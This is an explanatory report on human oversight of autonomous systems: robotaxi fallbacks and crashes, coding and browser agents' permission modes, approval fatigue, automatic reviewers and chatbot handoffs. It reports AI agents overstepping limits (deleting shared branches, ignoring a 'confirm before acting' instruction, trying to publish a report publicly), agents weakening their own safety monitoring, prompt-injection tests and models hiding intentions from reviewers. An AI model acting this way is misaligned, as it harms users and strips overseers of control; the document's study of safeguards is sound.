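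Cars with the most serious faults tend to stop in the worst places, and this is hard to avoid. A car that has only lost its connection still has working cameras, brakes and driving software. If it can drive without remote advice, it should also be able to reach the side of the road without it.

### What the companies say their vehicles do

Five companies described their fallback in the letters to Senator Markey.

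| Company | Situation | Stated response |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Lost or unstable connection | Drives on until it finds a suitable place to pull over |
| Aurora | No answer, for any reason | Makes a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway |
| Motional | Connection lost during a remote session | Moves to a safe position or keeps one, and makes a controlled stop |
| Nuro | Total loss of connection | Comes to "a safe state" |
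| Zoox | No connection | Can reach a minimal risk condition, for example by pulling over |

May Mobility withheld its fallback plans as confidential, and Tesla did not describe what its cars do when a connection fails.

Aurora makes the broadest commitment. Interiano writes that a truck's safety should not suffer if a specialist fails to respond "for whatever reason", which covers a busy specialist as well as a lost connection. The other four companies wrote mainly about lost connections. A fallback that only a lost connection can trigger does not help a car whose request is waiting in a queue. During the blackout, Waymo's cars were still connected, but some waited in intersections for an answer.

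The descriptions are also vague about where a vehicle stops. Nuro's "safe state" could be a parking space or a traffic lane. None of the five companies says how long its vehicles wait for an answer before timing out, or how often they reach the roadside.

### Where a stopped car is dangerous

The danger to a car stopped in a lane rises quickly with the speed of the traffic behind it. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 meters per second squared, needs about 26 meters to stop from 25 mph and about 104 meters from 65 mph. On a freeway, a car stopped just beyond a curve or a hill may be impossible to avoid.

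A car stopped on rail tracks is in even more danger, because a train can't steer around it and may need a very long distance to stop. A robotaxi stopped at a fire may be in no danger itself but can keep a fire engine from reaching the building. California's new reports on immobilized vehicles must cover both situations, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. The committee also cites a January 2023 letter in which San Francisco's transportation authority described unplanned stops lasting from minutes to hours, many at intersections and on transit routes. The letter relied on 911 calls and other public reports, so it probably missed many stops late at night.

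A designer can reduce these risks by having the car look for places to stop before it needs one. For example, the car could be programmed to wait before a rail crossing until there is room on the other side, and never to stop on the crossing if it can still move.

### A hundred stopped cars in Wuhan

On the evening of March 31, 2026, at least 100 Baidu Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads across Wuhan, China. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) attributes the number to a traffic police officer. The cars did not pull over, and some stood in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). The police reported no injuries, but Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions online videos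 of stopped robotaxis that other vehicles had hit from behind.

The most likely explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimal risk" routine that stopped them where they were. This account comes from *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. Baidu has not confirmed it. As of September, the company had published neither the cause nor its fixes, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

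If the explanation is right, the cars stopped in place as Baidu had designed them to. That can be reasonable for one car on a quiet street, but about a hundred cars did it together on some of the city's fastest roads. Because they all depended on the cloud, one fault blocked roads across the city. A spare operations center, which Waymo and Zoox both have, wouldn't help if the fault were in software that all the centers use. A car that can reach the roadside by itself is a more reliable protection.

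Chinese regulators seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. A draft mandatory national standard, completed in June, requires driving systems to rely on their own onboard controls when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, the 凤凰网 article reports. China also stopped issuing new permits in April, at least the second such pause after an incident involving Baidu, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Some cities resumed issuing permits after an industry-wide safety review ended in late June, The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports.

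Apollo Go suspended its whole Wuhan service on April 1 and resumed it in three districts about four months later, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). FintecDaily describes the districts as outlying areas with simpler roads. Restarting there limits the harm if the cars stop again, but doesn't show that Baidu has fixed the fault.

### When moving is worse: the Cruise crash

Most of these hazards are reasons for a car to move out of the way, but after a collision, moving can be the most dangerous thing it does.

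At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal stopped in front of a human-driven Nissan. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on with her underneath.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how the company had dealt with regulators. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined the two firms' timelines.

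| Time after the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits the woman at 18.6 mph and registers a side impact |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to move again, to pull over |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff in Arizona connect; the car is already pulling over |
| 5.8 s | The car detects a wheel problem, which makes it stop |
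| 8.8 s | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph |
| 2 min | A bystander's call alerts 911 dispatchers |
| 3 min | The car sends remote staff a 14-second video that leaves out the dragging |
| 8 min | Emergency responders are at the scene and ask remote staff, through the car, to keep it still |

Exponent traced the movement to two mistakes. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, so the software located her at the side of the car. After a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop, but after a side collision it had to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software looked for somewhere else to stop. If either judgment had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

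A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never identified them as part of a person. The car stopped after 20 feet only because her body interfered with a wheel; otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Remote staff had almost no chance to prevent this. The car moved for only about seven seconds and was already moving when they connected. Even with a stop button, an assistant would have had to understand the scene and react within a few seconds. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for remote assistance before moving, and suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move quickly. Waiting even 30 seconds would have given staff time to see the legs, though it would have delayed some late-evening traffic.

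It's less clear when the remote staff understood what had happened. According to a Cruise employee's interview notes from the following week, one operator saw the woman on the hood and heard "the bumps", and another saw the car pulling over. Koopman concludes that they seemed to know of the dragging almost at once. But the notes show only that they witnessed parts of it, and Quinn Emanuel couldn't interview either operator.

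Information then spread slowly inside the company. Cruise first classified the crash as minor, and nothing indicates that its staff or contractors called 911. A contractor at the scene noticed blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the robotaxi had stopped. But managers did not widely learn of the dragging until 3:45 a.m., when an engineering director worked it out from data at the remote assistance center and told colleagues.

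That director later prepared an explanation for regulators that remote staff had called the collision minor, so the car pulled over as designed. This doesn't fit the timeline, because the car set off 1.83 seconds after the impact and was already pulling over when the staff connected.

### What happened to Cruise

More than 100 Cruise employees knew of the dragging before the company met regulators on October 3. Cruise's representatives planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", but a poor internet connection interfered in three meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November.

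Cruise's chief executive resigned, the company dismissed nine executives, and it laid off 24% of its staff in December, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors ended its funding for Cruise in 2024, and the robotaxi service never returned.

Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", and Koopman also thinks the poor disclosure contributed more to the shutdown than the crash did. Their explanation is plausible, though the DMV might have restricted a car that could drag a pedestrian even if Cruise had been frank about it. The law firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators.

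### Santa Monica: stop, look, then move

A Waymo collision in January 2026 followed a better sequence, which the NTSB describes in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

On the morning of January 23, a nine-year-old got out of a car near a school in Santa Monica, California, and ran into the road from between two stopped vehicles. An empty Waymo traveling at 17 mph braked but hit the child, who fell and then walked to the curb with minor injuries. The Waymo stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, where it stayed until the police came.

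So the car moved after a human was involved, and the company did not depend on a bystander to call for help. But this was a much easier case than the Cruise crash, because the child had walked away, so nobody was under the car, and it was daylight.

The case also doesn't quite match Waymo's statement to Markey that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision even without confirmation from staff. The NTSB doesn't explain why this car stayed in its lane until the assistant directed it to the curb. Waymo may treat collisions with pedestrians differently. If it doesn't, its cars need a very reliable way to tell that nobody is underneath them before they pull over.

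After a crash, the senior assistants on Waymo's Event Response Team talk to riders and police and arrange towing. They also collect photos, police reports and sensor records for the company's reports to regulators. The Santa Monica assistant was probably on this team, though the NTSB doesn't specify. Giving one team the whole case should prevent some of the confusion at Cruise, where contractors in Arizona, contractors at the scene and managers elsewhere each knew only part of what had happened.

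### Handing the car to police and firefighters

Responders may need a stopped robotaxi to stay still, which can be just as urgent as needing it to move. At the Cruise crash, they had to free a woman from under a car they did not control. They could only ask remote staff in Arizona to keep it still, so her safety depended on those staff and a working connection.

A responder should therefore be able to disable the car on the spot. In 2023, activists immobilized robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods. This required no phone call or training, which would suit a firefighter, but anyone who wanted to block a street could do it just as easily. A control that only responders can use would prevent such abuse, but responders would need to know how it works on each company's vehicles.

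A field crew may take too long to arrive when a responder needs the car out of the way. California now allows emergency officials to move a driverless car themselves or have it moved. A firefighter who gets in and drives takes over the driving, so the software must release the controls and not resume by itself when the firefighter gets out. The company still has to explain how to move the car and send someone to collect it. If the company doesn't answer the phone, responders have to do its work during an emergency.

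### Riders who need to get out

In Wuhan, the car doors opened, but some riders were afraid to step into heavy traffic, according to GDN Online. If they stayed inside, another vehicle might hit the car.

Their experiences of asking for help varied widely. One rider's screen showed that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes the rider pressed the emergency button, reached an agent within seconds, and was told to get out and accept a refund, FintecDaily reports. Another told Chinese media that the system repeatedly cut off emergency calls from the car, and that reaching anyone took more than 20 calls to customer service. One passenger spent almost two hours on an elevated road before traffic police rescued them.

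Telling a rider to get out of the car is a safety decision, so the agent should first check the car's outside cameras for approaching traffic. If the connection is down, the agent can't see the road and should involve the police instead of leaving the decision to the rider. The company put the rider in that position, so it should remain responsible until the rider is off the road.

Remote staff can also stop a trip because of what riders do. Neuman (2026), in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*, reports that Waymo disabled a car and alerted police because two 15-year-olds were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from it. The police decide what happens to the riders, but the company has to choose where to hold the car. It also has to tell police accurately what its staff saw, because officers may act very differently if they expect real guns rather than toys.

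### Riders who don't wake up

Sometimes the rider doesn't answer. In its first nine months in Austin, Waymo's service led to 99 emergency call-outs for passengers who did not respond at the end of their trip, or about one every three days. Police and firefighters there call these passengers "sleepers", according to PCWPlus' *Elalszanak az utasok a robotaxikban, sorra riasztják miattuk a mentőket*, a Hungarian summary of a Bloomberg investigation from July 2026. Remote staff often can't tell whether such a rider is asleep, drunk or seriously ill. One Los Angeles passenger woke to find firefighters opening the door and asking if he was OK, according to The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026).

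A taxi driver would usually turn around, speak loudly and perhaps shake an unresponsive passenger's shoulder. In a robotaxi, this small task falls to an ambulance or fire crew.

Calling 911 is still reasonable when staff can't rule out an emergency. If missing a medical emergency is 1,000 times as bad as wasting a call-out, staff should call whenever the chance of an emergency is above 0.1%. As a result, many crews will arrive to find someone who is only asleep. The company has little financial reason to reduce these calls if the city pays for the crews.

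Waymo could first try louder alarms and a call to the rider's phone, or send its own field worker if one is very close. These attempts need a short time limit because the rider may have stopped breathing.

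## Software agents: approving, interrupting and taking over

Trained staff answer a robotaxi's requests for help, but a software agent's requests usually go to the person who gave it the task, who may be busy with something else. An *agent* here is an AI system that can act through tools, for example by editing files, running commands, using a browser or sending messages.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent issued a command to delete all branches whose names fit a pattern from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A designer could guard against this by blocking the agent's access to the server, having the user approve the plan or the command, having a second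 program check the command, or keeping backups from which the branches can be restored. Most current products combine several of these safeguards.

### Permission levels

Developers limit an agent with a *sandbox*, a technical boundary around what it can reach, and an *approval policy*, which determines when it must ask permission. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains how the company's coding agent, Codex, combines them. In the usual setup, Codex can read and change files in the project folder and run commands there without asking. It needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network, which is off by default. According to OpenAI's reference pages, users can also have Codex ask before every command outside a trusted set, or turn off the prompts. The sandbox can stay in place when the prompts are off, and it works even when nobody is paying attention.

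Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has six permission modes, which Anthropic's documentation describes as follows.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading project files, read-only commands | The user decides |
| Accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands in the project folder | The user decides |
| Plan | Reading and exploring | Edits wait until the user approves a plan |
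| Auto | Reading, edits in the project folder, and whatever a second model approves | The second model blocks them |
| Don't ask | What Manual mode allows, plus actions the user approved in advance | Claude Code denies them |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | A few built-in exceptions lead to a prompt or a denial |

Users can add their own rules to any mode, and a rule that forbids an action applies even in the last one. Such a rule is much stronger than a written request to the agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. In Claude Code's auto mode, the second model treats a request such as "don't push" as a reason to block the action, but the request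 can lose its effect if the software shortens a long conversation and drops that message.

Agents reach email, databases and other business systems through add-on tools called connectors. In Claude Code, an organization can require an approval prompt for particular connector tools, even if a user has given standing permission. Codex always requires approval for a tool whose maker has labeled it destructive, but this rule would not cover a tool that deletes customer records and lacks the label.

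### Reviewing a plan

A prompt about a single command comes after the agent has chosen its approach, while plan review lets the user correct the approach before the agent changes anything. *Magentic-UI*, a paper by Microsoft researchers (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), describes an experimental agent that first writes its plan as a list of steps in plain language, which the user can edit. If someone asks it to buy a charger for a Surface laptop, it might plan to search Amazon. A user who knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger can change that step in a few seconds.

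People seem to examine plans much more closely than commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many users who reject a plan probably just want to adjust a detail, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean the plan was dangerous. But most users know what they want and can check a plan against it, while a long technical command may mean little to them.

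An approved step such as "remove outdated records" doesn't specify which records to remove, and the agent may learn something halfway through that makes the plan obsolete. Magentic-UI therefore asks for approval again when it has to replan. In a small study of the system, some participants found this excessive when they had requested the change themselves.

### Taking over for passwords and payments

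Browser agents hand control to users for steps they should complete themselves. When a website requires a login, ChatGPT's agent pauses and prompts the user to take control of its browser. According to OpenAI's help pages, the agent captures no screenshots while the user is in control, which helps keep passwords private.

Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* divides sensitive steps into two groups. The agent may have the user take over to finalize a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. For other steps, such as sending a message, submitting a form or changing the user's data, it is meant to ask only for confirmation. The user can also take over at any time by clicking a button in the agent's tab, then hand control back by clicking "Resume" or "Give back task". Like the spoken exchange between pilots, this explicit return makes clear who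 has control.

The agent may still not know what the user did. Magentic-UI reminds a user who has taken over the browser to tell the agent about any changes. Otherwise the agent might, for example, add an item that the user has already put in the shopping cart.

A takeover at login protects the user's password, but the agent can still act inside the account afterward. OpenAI says the agent in its Atlas browser pauses on sensitive sites, such as banks, to make sure the user is watching. This puts the human on the loop for only the riskiest pages. OpenAI also says that when ChatGPT works through tools that a website provides, it asks for confirmation immediately before sending sensitive information, even if the user approved the site or task earlier. The user can then see what will be sent and where, which they could not have known when they approved the task.

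Takeover can also be inconvenient. Google's Spark agent can continue a task in a remote browser after the user closes their computer, but Google notes that the task stops at a sign-in page until the user takes over. A task started in the evening might therefore still be waiting there in the morning. In some cases, Google's password manager can prevent this by signing in to the site with the user's permission, without giving the agent the password.

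### Undo and logs

The approval decision matters less if the user can undo a mistake. Programmers can do this unusually well because version control software keeps earlier versions of their files. OpenAI advises users to save versions often so that they can roll back in small steps. Codex recommends letting the agent edit freely in folders under version control and giving it read-only access to others. By default, it also prevents the agent from writing to the folder that holds the version history, so the agent can't easily damage the saved versions.

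Version control can't restore work that was never saved to it. Before running a command that could discard such work, Claude Code checks for unsaved changes and passes the result to the model that reviews the command. Outside programming, many actions can't be undone, such as sending an email or publishing a file. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action. This would help practitioners decide which prompts to review carefully.

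Logs help people find out what an agent did while nobody was watching. Codex can record approval decisions and the results of actions, but it exports these records only if someone turns the feature on. OpenAI says its security team uses the logs when separate monitoring software reports something unusual on a computer. An AI system compares the user's request with what the agent did before passing its analysis to the team. ABC News reported in October 2026 that some OpenAI agents had weakened their own safety monitoring, so oversight can't depend only on the agent's cooperation.

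### Do people read approval prompts?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier count by Anthropic. An attentive user would approve nearly everything if nearly every request were safe, so these figures don't prove that users are careless. To measure attention, someone has to slip in a request that the user should reject.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with *approval fatigue*, in which people who answer many similar prompts stop examining them.

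The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a wrong approval. Developers may be more careful with a database their company depends on. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was preparing to replace manual approval as the default. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

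Many users also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run a setup script shows the script's name but not the commands inside it. These reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm, since people rarely report sessions that go well.

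Yan tested people without a software background, who may soon use such agents for everyday errands. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who decided on every action themselves blocked 59.6% of those seven. In a second group, a model approved harmless actions and passed all seven to the participants, who blocked 53.9%.

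A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules should have reduced the number of decisions made under pressure, but participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", so most decisions came back to them. They approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they saw, and the group blocked only about 40% of unwanted actions overall. It is unclear why they approved more than the other groups, though having written rules may have made them feel protected. The comparison is also imperfect because Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment.

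People in the first group did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they saw plain-language descriptions and only 18 prompts. Some of the unwanted actions they approved were also mild. For instance, nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Without that action, the group's approval rate for unwanted actions falls from 40% to 32%.

*Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because users may approve out of fatigue or pressure to deliver. A product that learned from such approvals would permanently allow actions that the user had approved without paying attention.

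### Having another model review first

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared five commercial agents with 21 research proposals and found that the commercial agents often make users choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they have little control over. Anthropic later made auto mode, which uses such a reviewer, the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Newer versions of Claude Code use it on every plan for interactive work in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

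The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so they can't influence the reviewer toward a bad decision. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason for the block and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

OpenAI's equivalent is called Auto-review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions inside the company:

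- 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review.
- The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720.
- It denied seven. The agent found a safer way in four of these cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

Users saw three prompts instead of the 720 they would have faced with manual approval. That saves a lot of attention, provided that few of the 713 approvals were mistakes, but the snapshot doesn't show how many were.

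In Anthropic's study with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it let through, so adding an inattentive human as a second check would have raised the total from 89.0% to 89.6%. An earlier version of the reviewer missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In those cases, it usually identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a *pull request*, a proposed change to shared code) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

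Auto mode also did better in real sessions, though the evidence is less clear. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who work on risky systems may prefer manual approval. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use.

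An automatic reviewer can face attackers too. In a *prompt injection*, someone plants instructions in a web page or file, hoping an agent will follow them. In tests commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average even with permission checks off, so the result is stronger evidence of the models' own resistance than of the reviewer's effectiveness.

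These results make a good case for replacing habitual approval clicks with automatic review, but they don't show that it beats careful human review. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review isn't designed to catch a model that strategically hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where actions aren't reviewed.

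### How oversight changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed how people supervised Claude Code before auto mode became the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted a larger share of *turns*, where a turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it next stops. People with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

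The most common reason for interrupting an agent, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Most interruptions therefore don't seem to be about preventing harm. Unlike an approval, an interruption may come after the agent has already acted, so it works well for a mistake in code but badly for an email sent to the wrong person.

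The agent's own questions are another form of oversight. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and requested approval in 11%. The study doesn't show whether it asked at the right moments. Anthropic recommends training models to ask when they are uncertain, yet according to its documentation, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without clarifying questions. The company should check whether this leads to more work that users have to undo, since a model that reviews commands for danger won't detect when the agent is building the wrong thing.

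The study also covered agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. Anthropic's classifier labeled 73% of nearly a million actions as having some human involvement and 0.8% as irreversible. Anthropic treats the 73% figure as an upper limit because the classifier sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. At the 0.8% rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would take four irreversible ones.

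### How much occasional help achieves

To measure how much a small amount of human help could add, Mozannar and colleagues gave the agent Magentic-UI 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, calculations and work with files. The agent completed 30.3% of the tasks by itself. With help from a simulated user, a language model given a human-written solution plan for each task, it completed 51.9%. It requested help in only 10% of tasks, about once in each of those.

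The requests for help can't explain the whole gain, because an increase of 21.6 percentage points is about 35 tasks and the agent asked for help in about 16. The simulated user also gave feedback on plans before work began and supplied the final answer itself in 18% of tasks. In a second test, the simulated user had no solution plans but ran on a stronger model than the agent. The completion rate was 42.6%, and the agent asked for help in 4.3% of tasks.

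These simulated users were always available and never tired, and the first one knew far more about the tasks than most real users would. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Current agents fail less often, so users would now have fewer failures to fix. The experiment still shows that a well-informed person can contribute a lot through the plan and the final check, without watching each step.

Real users are less reliable at that final check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and the participant and agent got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. One participant ordered pizza and side dishes. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, but the cart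 held only two. Users therefore need to see the cart itself, because an agent's account of its work can contain the same errors as the work.

The researchers then designed a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with another 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but a clearer display can apparently make people feel better informed without improving their reviews.

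### What selective review misses

Reviewing only the important actions would leave people more attention for each. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each review takes 10 seconds. Reviewing every action would take about 2.8 hours. If only 50 are irreversible, reviewing those would take about 8 minutes.

The saving depends on software that can identify the 50 irreversible actions. Suppose 10 of them are harmful, and an attentive reviewer catches 80% of the harmful actions they see, while a tired one catches only 20%. Suppose also that realistic software finds 45 of the 50 and wrongly flags 19 harmless actions, so the reviewer sees 64.

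| Arrangement | Review time | Harmful actions that run, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Review everything, always attentive | 2.8 hours | 2 |
| Review everything, tired | 2.8 hours | 8 |
| Perfect sorting, attentive | 8 minutes | 2 |
| Sorter misses 5 actions, 1 of them harmful | 11 minutes | 2.8 |
| Sorter misses 5 actions, all harmful | 11 minutes | 6 |

The last two sorters are equally accurate by the usual measure, since both find 90% of the irreversible actions, but one is much more dangerous because its mistakes fall on the harmful cases. This could easily happen, for example if harmful deletions tend to be inside scripts with ordinary names. Selective review still does better than tired review in the table, but the reviewer would have no sign that five harmful actions had got through.

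Magentic-UI uses two stages to determine when to ask the user before acting. First, its developers labeled each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system asks before actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and runs those that never are, such as scrolling, without asking. For actions that may be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a language model then decides whether to ask.

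Yan tested such sorting by having a language model classify 120 tools from their descriptions, according to what they could do, such as spending or deleting. If a user had forbidden one category, the system would have failed to stop 14% of the tools in it. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this only to 11%, because the model was confident in most of its mistakes. The set deliberately included difficult tools, so the error rate in ordinary use may be lower.

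Sorting actions by whether they can be undone also misses some harms. Reading private messages changes nothing on the computer, so a sorter could treat it as safe, but the loss of privacy can't be undone once the agent's developer or an attacker has learned what the messages said. The rule for deciding when a car should request help also applies here, as long as the loss from an error includes lost privacy.

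A company can look for missed actions by checking a random sample of those that ran without review. In the example, a sample of 20 would have about a 10% chance of including one of the five, so a single user would learn little from it. A developer that pooled samples from thousands of consenting users could measure the error rate well.

### How agents differ from robotaxis

A software agent is usually safe while it waits for approval. It doesn't block a fire engine, as a stopped robotaxi can, and the user can answer an hour later. Products can therefore refuse an action when nobody is there to approve it. By default, Claude Code denies actions that need approval when it runs without a person present, and Codex doesn't run an action if the automatic reviewer times out.

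Stopping may sometimes be worse than finishing, though, for example when an agent has moved half the records in a database or has shut down a service to update it. The designer can have the agent ask before the first step of such a sequence, and can group the steps so that either all of them take effect or none does.

Agents are also harder to oversee than cars because a user may see nothing wrong with an action that causes harm, while a remote assistant can usually see the cones or the parked truck. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action. Suppose an agent asks to copy a customer list into a folder, and an hour later asks to share that folder with a supplier. Both requests look ordinary, and only someone who remembers the first would see the problem with the second. A good approval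 prompt would show what the folder contains and who would gain access, not just the command. The paper also cites work showing that the action an agent carries out can differ from the one the user approved.

*Let the Agent Do It?* also observes that an agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than the user wanted. It notes that agents are designed to look for another way when a user denies a request, which is useful when the other way is safer. In one incident at Anthropic, however, after an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public website. The automatic reviewer stopped it.

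Finally, there may be no trained operator. Waymo certifies its assistants for each type of question, but anyone can answer an agent's prompts, including people who don't understand them. Users want the task finished, which gives them a reason to click "allow". A customer service chatbot can transfer a difficult case to staff, but someone working alone with a coding agent often has nobody to ask.

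Users may also run several agents at once. Most participants in the Magentic-UI study who discussed it preferred to leave tasks running in the background, and Mozannar and colleagues think the number of agents people can use is limited mainly by their ability to oversee them. Such a user is like a remote assistant overseeing a small fleet, but has no supervisor or scheduled breaks.

Companies can have a second person review an agent's work when the stakes justify it. Software teams already have a colleague read a pull request before it is merged into the shared code. By default, Claude Code's auto mode blocks the agent from merging a change that no human has approved. The colleague sees the finished change and can take time to understand it, so they can judge it far better than someone answering a series of prompts in the middle of other work.

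## AI customer service and chat: transferring a person to human staff

A customer service chatbot can transfer a case it can't resolve to human staff, because the company using it usually employs people too. It usually hands over the whole conversation, whereas a robotaxi sends one question to remote staff and keeps driving. The customer can ask for the transfer, give up while waiting, or be angry by the time a person takes over.

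### How a transfer runs

Suppose a customer's new washing machine arrives with a dented door. The customer wants the $600 back, but the company lets its chatbot refund at most $200. A good transfer would go like this:

1. The chatbot recognizes that the decision is beyond its authority, or the customer asks for a person.
2. It chooses the department. This case belongs with refunds, but the words "washing machine" and "door" could send it to technical support.
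3. It passes on a summary: who the customer is, what they want, what the chatbot has tried or promised, and what remains to be decided.
4. It tells the customer how long the wait will be, and offers a callback if the wait is long.
5. The employee opens by restating the problem, for example that the door arrived dented and the customer wants a refund, not a repair.
6. The chatbot leaves, or stays to help the employee.

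If the company skips the third step, the customer has to start again. Support chats on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, averaged 7.7 minutes and about seven exchanges, according to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). A customer transferred near the end of such a chat without a summary could lose most of that time. The employee might also suggest a remedy that has already failed, or refuse something the chatbot promised.

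When a customer explains the problem again from the start, the employee benefits from hearing it without the chatbot's interpretation. A chatbot that misunderstood the customer will write a mistaken summary, so the summary should quote the customer's own request and link to the full conversation. The employee's opening restatement of the problem then lets the customer correct any remaining errors, much as the receiving doctor's restatement lets the outgoing doctor correct errors in the I-PASS hospital program.

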